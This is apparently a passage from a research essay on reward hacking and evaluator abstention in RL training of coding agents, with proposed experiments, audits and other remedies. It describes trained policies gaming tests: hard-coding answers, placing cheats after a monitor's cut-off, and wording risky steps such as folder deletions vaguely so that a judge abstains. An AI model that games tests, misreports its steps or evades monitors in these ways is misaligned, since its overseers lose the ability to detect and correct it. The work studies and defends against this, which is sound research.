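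Once a measure becomes part of the reward, it is much less useful for detection. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a model to write programs that had to pass one visible test. The model could cheat by writing a program that simply returned the test's expected answer. Other tests, which did not affect the reward, revealed the cheating. Zhou and Tao's monitor cut off the reasoning early, had the model answer from there, and penalised responses whose final program was already settled by then.

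They trained with two versions of this monitor, using three random seeds for each. All six runs ended with a median reading of zero, but the policies cheated in 9% to 16% of responses in three runs and in 88% to 94% in the other three. Both low and high cheating rates occurred with each version of the monitor. The policies that mostly cheated had learned to begin with generic remarks about planning or reading the tests, so the cheat came after the cut. Six runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that the median reading can be zero even when a policy cheats in about 90% of responses.

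*Better Call Reward* describes a similar failure in legal reasoning, where the policy gamed both the reward and a diagnostic score designed to catch reward hacking. Likewise, a low rate of flagged steps is weak evidence of safety if training penalised those flags. Developers can use the frozen evaluator to detect that the policy's steps have changed, but they need the gold check to find out whether those steps have become riskier.

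### Plant known risky steps

A reading near zero can also mean that the detector isn't working. Zhou and Tao tested a probe as a monitor. Before training, it distinguished cheating from honest programs fairly well (AUROC 0.775) when it read the activations at the end of the program. During training, it read them after an added question about truthfulness, and its score was about one in a billion from the first recorded update. In each of the three runs, at least 95% of responses were cheating programs.

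A few planted examples would probably have revealed the fault at once. To test a step evaluator, developers would insert harmful steps into copies of recorded runs, keep those copies out of training, and count how many of the inserted steps the evaluator flags, passes and skips. The test is most informative when the action stays the same and only its description changes. Suppose the evaluator skips 10 of 100 planted deletions when the accompanying notes are in the starting policy's style, but 65 of the same 100 when the notes are in the trained policy's style. The new style must then be causing the extra abstentions. This test covers only harms the developers thought of, so it can supplement a random audit but not replace it.

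Researchers can also test their detection methods by planting a known flaw in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an environment called CHERRL for this purpose in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. CHERRL adds a bonus to a judge's normal score whenever a response has a certain feature, such as self-praise, and records the normal score separately. They date the start of hacking to the update at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature pass set thresholds.

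The policy exploited the planted flaw in six of eight settings, starting between update 68 and update 478. It took longer to exploit features that rarely occurred in good answers. Two monitors that read the policy's reasoning one training step at a time missed three of the six cases. An agent that compared early and late responses found all six and estimated when each began with an average error of 20 updates, even though it was not given the normal score separately. This favours comparing checkpoints over inspecting training steps one at a time.

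### An experiment that would answer the question

CHERRL is a good template for the missing routing test because its designers know the flaw and keep a score that the flaw doesn't affect. To adapt it to abstention, the judge would score every step and store the results, and a separate rule would withhold some of the scores from training.

The policy could be a coding agent in a sandbox, with tasks that offer a risky shortcut, such as deleting a data folder so that a failing test is skipped. A program would compare the files before and after each step, so the gold check would not depend on the agent's description of its work. The starting policy must sometimes take the shortcut and sometimes describe it vaguely, so the researchers may have to add examples to the fine-tuning data, as Lyu and colleagues did.

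The experiment needs at least five arms. In this design, the judge gives 0 to a sound step and −1 to a risky one.

| Arm | Step feedback used in training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full scoring | All of the judge's scores | Measures how risk changes without abstention |
| Patterned abstention | Only scores above a confidence threshold, with a default of 0 | Tests the case of interest |
| Random abstention | The same coverage, but with the withheld scores chosen at random | Separates the effect of the pattern from that of having fewer scores |
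| Low default | As in patterned abstention, but with a default of −1 | Tests whether the default value drives the shift |
| Gold reward | The gold check's verdict on every step | Shows what the policy can learn from accurate feedback |

The gold arm, which uses correct labels as the reward, helps to explain why a model failed to improve. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that two small models did not become more accurate when trained against a judge. The larger model gained 5.4 percentage points when trained with correct labels, so the judge was the reason it had not improved. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with correct labels, so the judge may not have been the cause.

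A sixth arm should use an evaluator that abstains whenever a step contains some common phrase. If the policy doesn't exploit even this obvious gap, finding no routing in the other arms would be weak evidence against routing.

The two main measures both use a frozen copy of the starting evaluator in every arm. One is the number of risky steps per task that this copy would skip, and the other is the share of all risky steps that it would skip. The share alone is not enough. If penalties eliminated the scored risks in the table at the start of this section but left the unscored ones unchanged, the share would rise without any increase in unscored risk.

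The experiment also needs more runs than many studies of reward hacking have used. Zhou and Tao point out that even a perfect split between two arms of three runs each gives a p-value of 0.1. With ten runs per arm, routing in seven runs of one arm and one run of the other would give a p-value of about 0.02. Before training, the researchers should record each gap's exposure and their prediction of which gap the policy will use first.

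| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both measures rise with patterned abstention, but not with random abstention, full scoring or the low default | Strong evidence for routing |
| Both measures rise by similar amounts in all arms | Drift without pressure |
| Risk grows equally with patterned and random abstention, and the share that the frozen evaluator would skip stays the same | Too few penalties, but no routing |
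| Coverage falls with patterned abstention, but the additional unscored steps are harmless | The policy avoids scoring without taking more risks |
| Neither measure rises with patterned abstention, although the policy exploits the obvious gap in the sixth arm | Evidence against routing for gaps with similar exposure |

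## Which designs weaken the incentive, and what do they cost?

No published experiment appears to test routing directly or to test a remedy for it. Researchers have trained models with audits, evidence-seeking judges and grouped criteria, but to address related problems. The case for penalising unscored steps rests on arithmetic and analogy. The main test of a channel for reporting defects involved no training.

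### Penalise abstention

In the worked example, a risky step that adds 0.4 to the expected outcome reward is worth +0.22 when vague wording makes the judge abstain 80% of the time. If every unscored step loses d, the value becomes

V = 0.22 − 0.8 × d,

which reaches zero at d = 0.275. In other words, the developer lowers the default value from 0 to −0.275.

A harmless step on which the judge abstains 10% of the time then loses 0.0275 on average. Over 40 such steps, the loss would total 1.1, which is more than the outcome reward of 1 for a successful run. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a loss that all attempts share has no effect, but a policy could still gain by taking fewer steps or merging several into one.

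A penalty of 0.275 is also too small if the policy finds wording that makes the judge abstain every time. The step is then worth 0.4 − d, so the penalty has to be 0.4, which lowers the reward for each harmless step by 0.04. Even then, a risky step loses less reward when it is described vaguely than when it is described plainly, so training still favours vagueness among runs that take the risk.

Penalizing steps the judge abstains on does the most harm to unusual but sound work. Suppose an agent uses an obscure but correct repair method, and the judge abstains on it 60% of the time. If each abstention carries a penalty of 0.4, the step loses 0.24 on average. If the method adds only 0.2 to the expected outcome reward, training discourages it.

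Experiments in which the policy itself can answer "I don't know" suggest that the size of a penalty matters a great deal. Bottman and Oblomkov gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, and compared several values of λ with a threshold λ*.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Share of problems the trained model declined |
|---|---|
| λ*/4 | 1% and 3% in two runs (2% before training) |
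| 1.25 λ* | 11% of problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and 1% of the rest |
| 4 λ* | At least 99% in both runs |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A high penalty on unscored steps might similarly lead a model to avoid sound steps that are hard to judge. Developers could start with a low penalty and watch which types of step disappear as they raise it.

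### Audit unscored steps at random

A flat penalty on unscored steps falls on harmful and harmless ones alike, because the evaluator has not judged which are which. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a related limit for automatic checkers that accept some wrong responses. The training record would be identical if the right and wrong responses among the accepted ones were swapped, so no method that relies on this record alone can guarantee fewer wrong responses without putting correct ones at risk. Telling harmful unscored steps from harmless ones likewise requires information from another source.

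A random audit can provide it. Suppose the developer applies a gold check to a share q of unscored steps and subtracts P for each harmful one. The vaguely described risky step is then worth

V = 0.22 − 0.8 × q × P.

A perfect audit does not penalize sound steps. With such an audit, the developer must check 27.5% of unscored steps to remove the gain if the penalty is 1, but only 5.5% if the penalty is 5.

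If the auditor catches only a share t of harmful steps, the required audit rate is 0.275/(t × P). The auditor may also wrongly flag a share f of sound steps. The table compares four invented auditors, again with a judge that abstains on 10% of sound steps.

| Auditor | Audit rate needed with a penalty of 1 | Audit rate needed with a penalty of 5 | Average loss per sound step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 27.5% | 5.5% | 0 |
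| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 10% | 39% | 7.9% | 0.004 |
| Catches 40%, wrongly flags 30% | 69% | 14% | 0.021 |
| Catches 20%, wrongly flags 20% | Not possible | 27.5% | 0.0275 |

The last auditor flags harmful and sound steps equally often, so its audits amount to a flat penalty on abstention and burden sound steps just as much. In general, auditing burdens sound steps f/t times as much as the flat penalty does. Raising P reduces the number of audits but not this burden.

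*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar condition for training with a noisy grader. The gap in average advantage between good and bad responses is proportional to 1 minus the sum of the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates. If that number is negative, training favours the bad responses. For an auditor, the same number is t − f.

Moderate random errors may do little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak unit-test score of 0.892 when both error rates were 5% and 0.869 when both were 30%. When both were 50%, which makes the verdicts uninformative, the peak was 0.781. Nearly all of these results come from single runs.

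Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the auditor reads the policy's notes and catches only 20% of vaguely described risks, the policy still gains from taking the risky step, even when every unscored step is audited and the penalty is 1. The file comparison in the proposed routing experiment would avoid this problem.

### Training with audits

Two research groups have trained policies with partial audits, though they audited responses that a weak checker had accepted, not steps that it had skipped. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Wong and colleagues' coding environment, where a passing response gets a reward of 3.5 and one that only compiles gets 0.5. The model was already cheating in 24% of its responses when training started. A stronger check examined about a third of the passing responses, and each cheat it caught got a reward of −2.5.

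Random audits did not consistently reduce cheating. In the last ten of 40 training steps, the policy cheated in 46% to 56% of responses across three runs, compared with 53% without audits. This is probably because cheating still earned more than an honest failure on problems the policy couldn't solve honestly. At the 33% audit rate, cheating earned an average of 3.5 − 0.33 × 6 = 1.52, while an honest failure earned 0.5. Removing that gain would have required auditing half of the passing responses.

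Li and colleagues then used the same penalty and budget rule but first audited the groups with the fewest passing responses. Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten training steps in all three runs, with about half as many audits. The difference comes from GRPO, which gives a cheat an advantage of +3.75 if it is the only passing response in a group of 16, but +0.56 if it is one of 12. Auditing a cheat that is the only passing response therefore prevents much more reinforcement.

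The penalty for being caught cheating also had to be worse than the score for an ordinary failure. When caught cheats earned 0.5 instead of −2.5, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left cheating at 46%. This fits the earlier finding that dropping flagged responses discourages cheating less than penalising them does.

Very large penalties did not make up for too few audits. With only 10% of passing responses audited and a penalty reward of −11.5, cheating fell to 2% and then climbed back to 10% by the end of training. One likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16, a single penalised response cannot have an advantage below −3.75, however large the penalty, and each of the others gets up to about +0.25, including any cheats that escaped the audit. The calculation that a penalty of 5 allows an audit rate of 5.5% may therefore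 be too optimistic for GRPO.

Moya and colleagues had more success with random audits, on a simpler task. Their half-billion-parameter model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the checker tested only the last two. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted responses brought correctness to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% from auditing all of them.

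Their method adds a correction to the update and leaves the reward unchanged. The correction makes the audited errors less likely, and the researchers remove the part of it that would slow the rise in acceptance. This shifts probability from accepted errors to correct responses. The task had one obvious shortcut, so correcting the audited cases probably generalised to the rest more easily than it would for an agent with many ways to cause harm.

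An auditor of unscored steps might copy the targeting rule by starting with runs that succeed where most attempts fail. Nobody has tested this. Both papers assume that the stronger check is accurate, and Li and colleagues warn that a policy would move towards any blind spots in that check.

### Make "not applicable" checkable

A judge may return "not applicable" when a criterion does apply. One defence is to use an independent rule to determine whether it applies. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule to train coding agents. Before each action, the agent forecasts whether the check it is about to run will pass, fail or give no result (NA), and states whether it trusts the forecast or abstains. Running the command then determines the actual result.

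On steps where the check passes or fails, a correct trusted forecast normally earns 0.05, a wrong one loses 0.0625, and abstaining loses 0.02. A trusted forecast of NA on these steps counts as wrong. Correctly forecasting NA earns no reward, because the agent could cause an NA at any time by obfuscating the test command.

A small loophole seems to remain, because a test whose result the checker can't read scores 0. That is more than the agent gets for abstaining, or gets on average for trusting a forecast with less than a 56% chance of being right. The outcome reward probably limits use of this loophole, since the agent needs readable test results to repair the program. Ge and colleagues also screened 2,442 commands that touched test files and found no reward hacking.

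Their largest model resolved 57.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, when trained with both forecasts and step rewards. It resolved 54.2% with forecasts but no step rewards, and 51.0% without forecasts. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the NA rule.

The lesson carries over to evaluators only by analogy, because here the policy itself produces both the NA and the abstention. For a judge's evaluations, a program could check the policy's commands for file deletions. If a step deleted files, the data-loss criterion would apply, and a "not applicable" from the judge would count as a fail or trigger a second review. Developers would have to write such a rule for each kind of harm, so the rules would not cover harms they had not foreseen.

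### Look for evidence before abstaining

A judge may abstain because the transcript lacks the evidence it needs. Passing the case to a stronger judge doesn't help if that judge reads the same transcript. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to request inspections of the computer an agent has been using. The judge lists checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. In at most two rounds, a second model then investigates the unresolved checks by opening files, menus or settings.

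Training rewards the judge as follows:

| Final verdict | Without inspection | After inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These rewards favour inspection only when the judge is unsure. If the judge has a 60% chance of being right from the screenshots alone, an immediate verdict earns 0.32 on average, and inspecting is better if it raises that chance above 62%. If the judge starts at 80%, inspection has to raise the chance above 96%. The table also penalises abstaining more than a wrong verdict, so under Chow's rule the judge should always give a verdict in the end, even if it has to guess.

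The trained judge, which has 4 billion parameters, gave verdicts that matched program-checked outcomes 74.1% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. GPT-5.4, prompted with examples, gave matching verdicts 68.7% of the time and used about twice as much computation for inspections. On the desktop benchmark, the trained judge's match rate rose from 74.1% without inspection to 82.0% with up to two rounds of inspection.

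Wang and colleagues then froze the trained judge and used it to train an agent. Only a "success" verdict earned a reward, so an unresolved run received 0, the same as a failure. Of the trained judge's verdicts, 0.4% were unresolved, compared with 1.9% of an untrained judge's. The agent solved 47.1% of 280 tasks in at least one of four attempts, up from 43.9% before training. When trained with the untrained judge's rewards instead, it solved 45.7%, or four fewer tasks.

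This is good evidence that a judge can learn to resolve uncertainty instead of abstaining. But the judge scored whole runs, and inspecting a computer afterwards may not reveal what a deleted directory contained. Before a destructive step, the system would need to inspect the files or save a copy. Inspections also take time, and training the judge requires tasks whose outcomes a program can verify.

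### Stop good steps from paying for bad ones

The minimum rule stops easy successes from making up for a serious failure, but it can miss that failure if the evaluator abstains on the worst item. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a compromise for medical rubrics. A language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups, and a group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, and the group loses its credit if the response triggers that clause, for example by delaying urgent care.

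Suppose three equally weighted criteria form one group, and a response meets two of them. Adding up the criteria would give the response two-thirds of the credit, but the grouped reward gives it none. In the file-deletion example, putting "repairs the fault" and "preserves user data" in one group would cancel the credit for the repair.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model three times under each of several versions of the reward. They measured its score on a benchmark's detailed rubrics, which resemble the training reward, and its appropriateness according to doctors' criteria that they kept out of training.

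| Training reward | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping recovered over a third of the lost appropriateness without lowering the rubric score. Keeping the sum but shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. Partial credit within each group gave 36.3, so strict all-or-nothing credit doesn't seem essential. The important change may be that no criterion earned credit by itself.

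The trained model was still well below the untrained one, partly because the groups' scores are added together, so extra material still raised the reward. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Grouping can also weaken the training signal. With all criteria in one group, about two-thirds of the sampled sets of responses received identical rewards, which produce no update under GRPO.

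The judge in these experiments could not abstain. If it could, and the system dropped any criterion it abstained on from the group, a policy that hid the data loss would still get full credit for the repair. A group should therefore count as unmet if the judge abstained on any of its criteria, until someone checks it, although this again penalises sound work that is hard to judge.

In the paper, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points but the grouped reward by only 2.2. Recommending a needless test raised the summed reward by 0.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 5.8. Before any training, a developer could run a similar inexpensive test by making descriptions of risky steps vaguer and seeing whether the reward rises.

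### Give the policy a way to report a defect

A policy may take a risky shortcut because the task can't be completed honestly, for example when a test is broken. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight leading models nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some runs included a tool for reporting the faulty test to an independent authority, and some included a document that prohibited editing the tests or hard-coding answers. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

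| What the model had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Written prohibition only | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the prohibition, six of the eight models stopped cheating completely, and the share of problems solved did not change significantly. The models used the tool in 16% of runs when they had it alone and in 26% when they also had the prohibition. In 153 of 154 reports, they named the real defect. The models often noticed defects without mentioning them in their answers. Across all conditions, they raised a concern in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs, but in their submitted answers in 12%.

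The tool's instructions also told models that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the tool's measured effect includes the effect of that advice. The sample was also small, with only nine problems. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more with either measure alone than with neither, and cheated less only when it had both.

Gomez trained no model, so the reports might become less accurate during training. In the worked example, a confirmed report would need a reward of 0.22 to match the vaguely described risky step. If unconfirmed reports earned that much, a policy could learn to call every hard task broken. Masking a run whenever the policy files a report would create a similar problem, because a masked run leaves the policy better off than a failed one. The reward should therefore depend on someone confirming the defect, which adds the work of investigating each report.

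### Combining remedies, and when to force a score

Small improvements can together weaken the incentive considerably. Suppose inspections reduce the judge's abstention on vaguely described risks from 80% to 65%. The risky step's value then falls from 0.22 to 0.085, and the audit rate needed with a penalty of 1 falls from 27.5% to 13%. If a confirmed report of the broken test also earns 0.1, reporting becomes the better choice even without audits. Withholding some scores at random, as Rubric Dropout does with criteria, would make the remaining gaps harder to exploit. Masking is still reasonable for failures that the policy can't cause, or for a random share of carefully selected cases, as in the experiments on long responses.

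Developers can also make the judge score every step, which has the same effect as having it audit every step it would have left unscored. If the judge flags a share t of the harmful steps it would have skipped, the risky step is worth 0.22 − 0.8 × t, so the gain disappears once t reaches 27.5%. If it flags 60% of those harmful steps and 20% of the sound ones, the risky step is worth −0.26 and sound steps lose 0.02 on average. This deters the risky step more than the flat penalty of 0.275 does, and sound steps lose less. But if a reassuring note reduces t to 10%, the risky step is still worth +0.14, and the flat penalty works better.

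Requiring the evaluator to score every step is better when nobody follows up on abstentions and its guesses still separate harmful steps from sound ones, even for steps that the policy describes vaguely. Abstention is more useful when it triggers an inspection, an audit or a human review. An irreversible action has to wait for that review. For example, a command to delete a directory has to be held until someone has checked what the directory contains.
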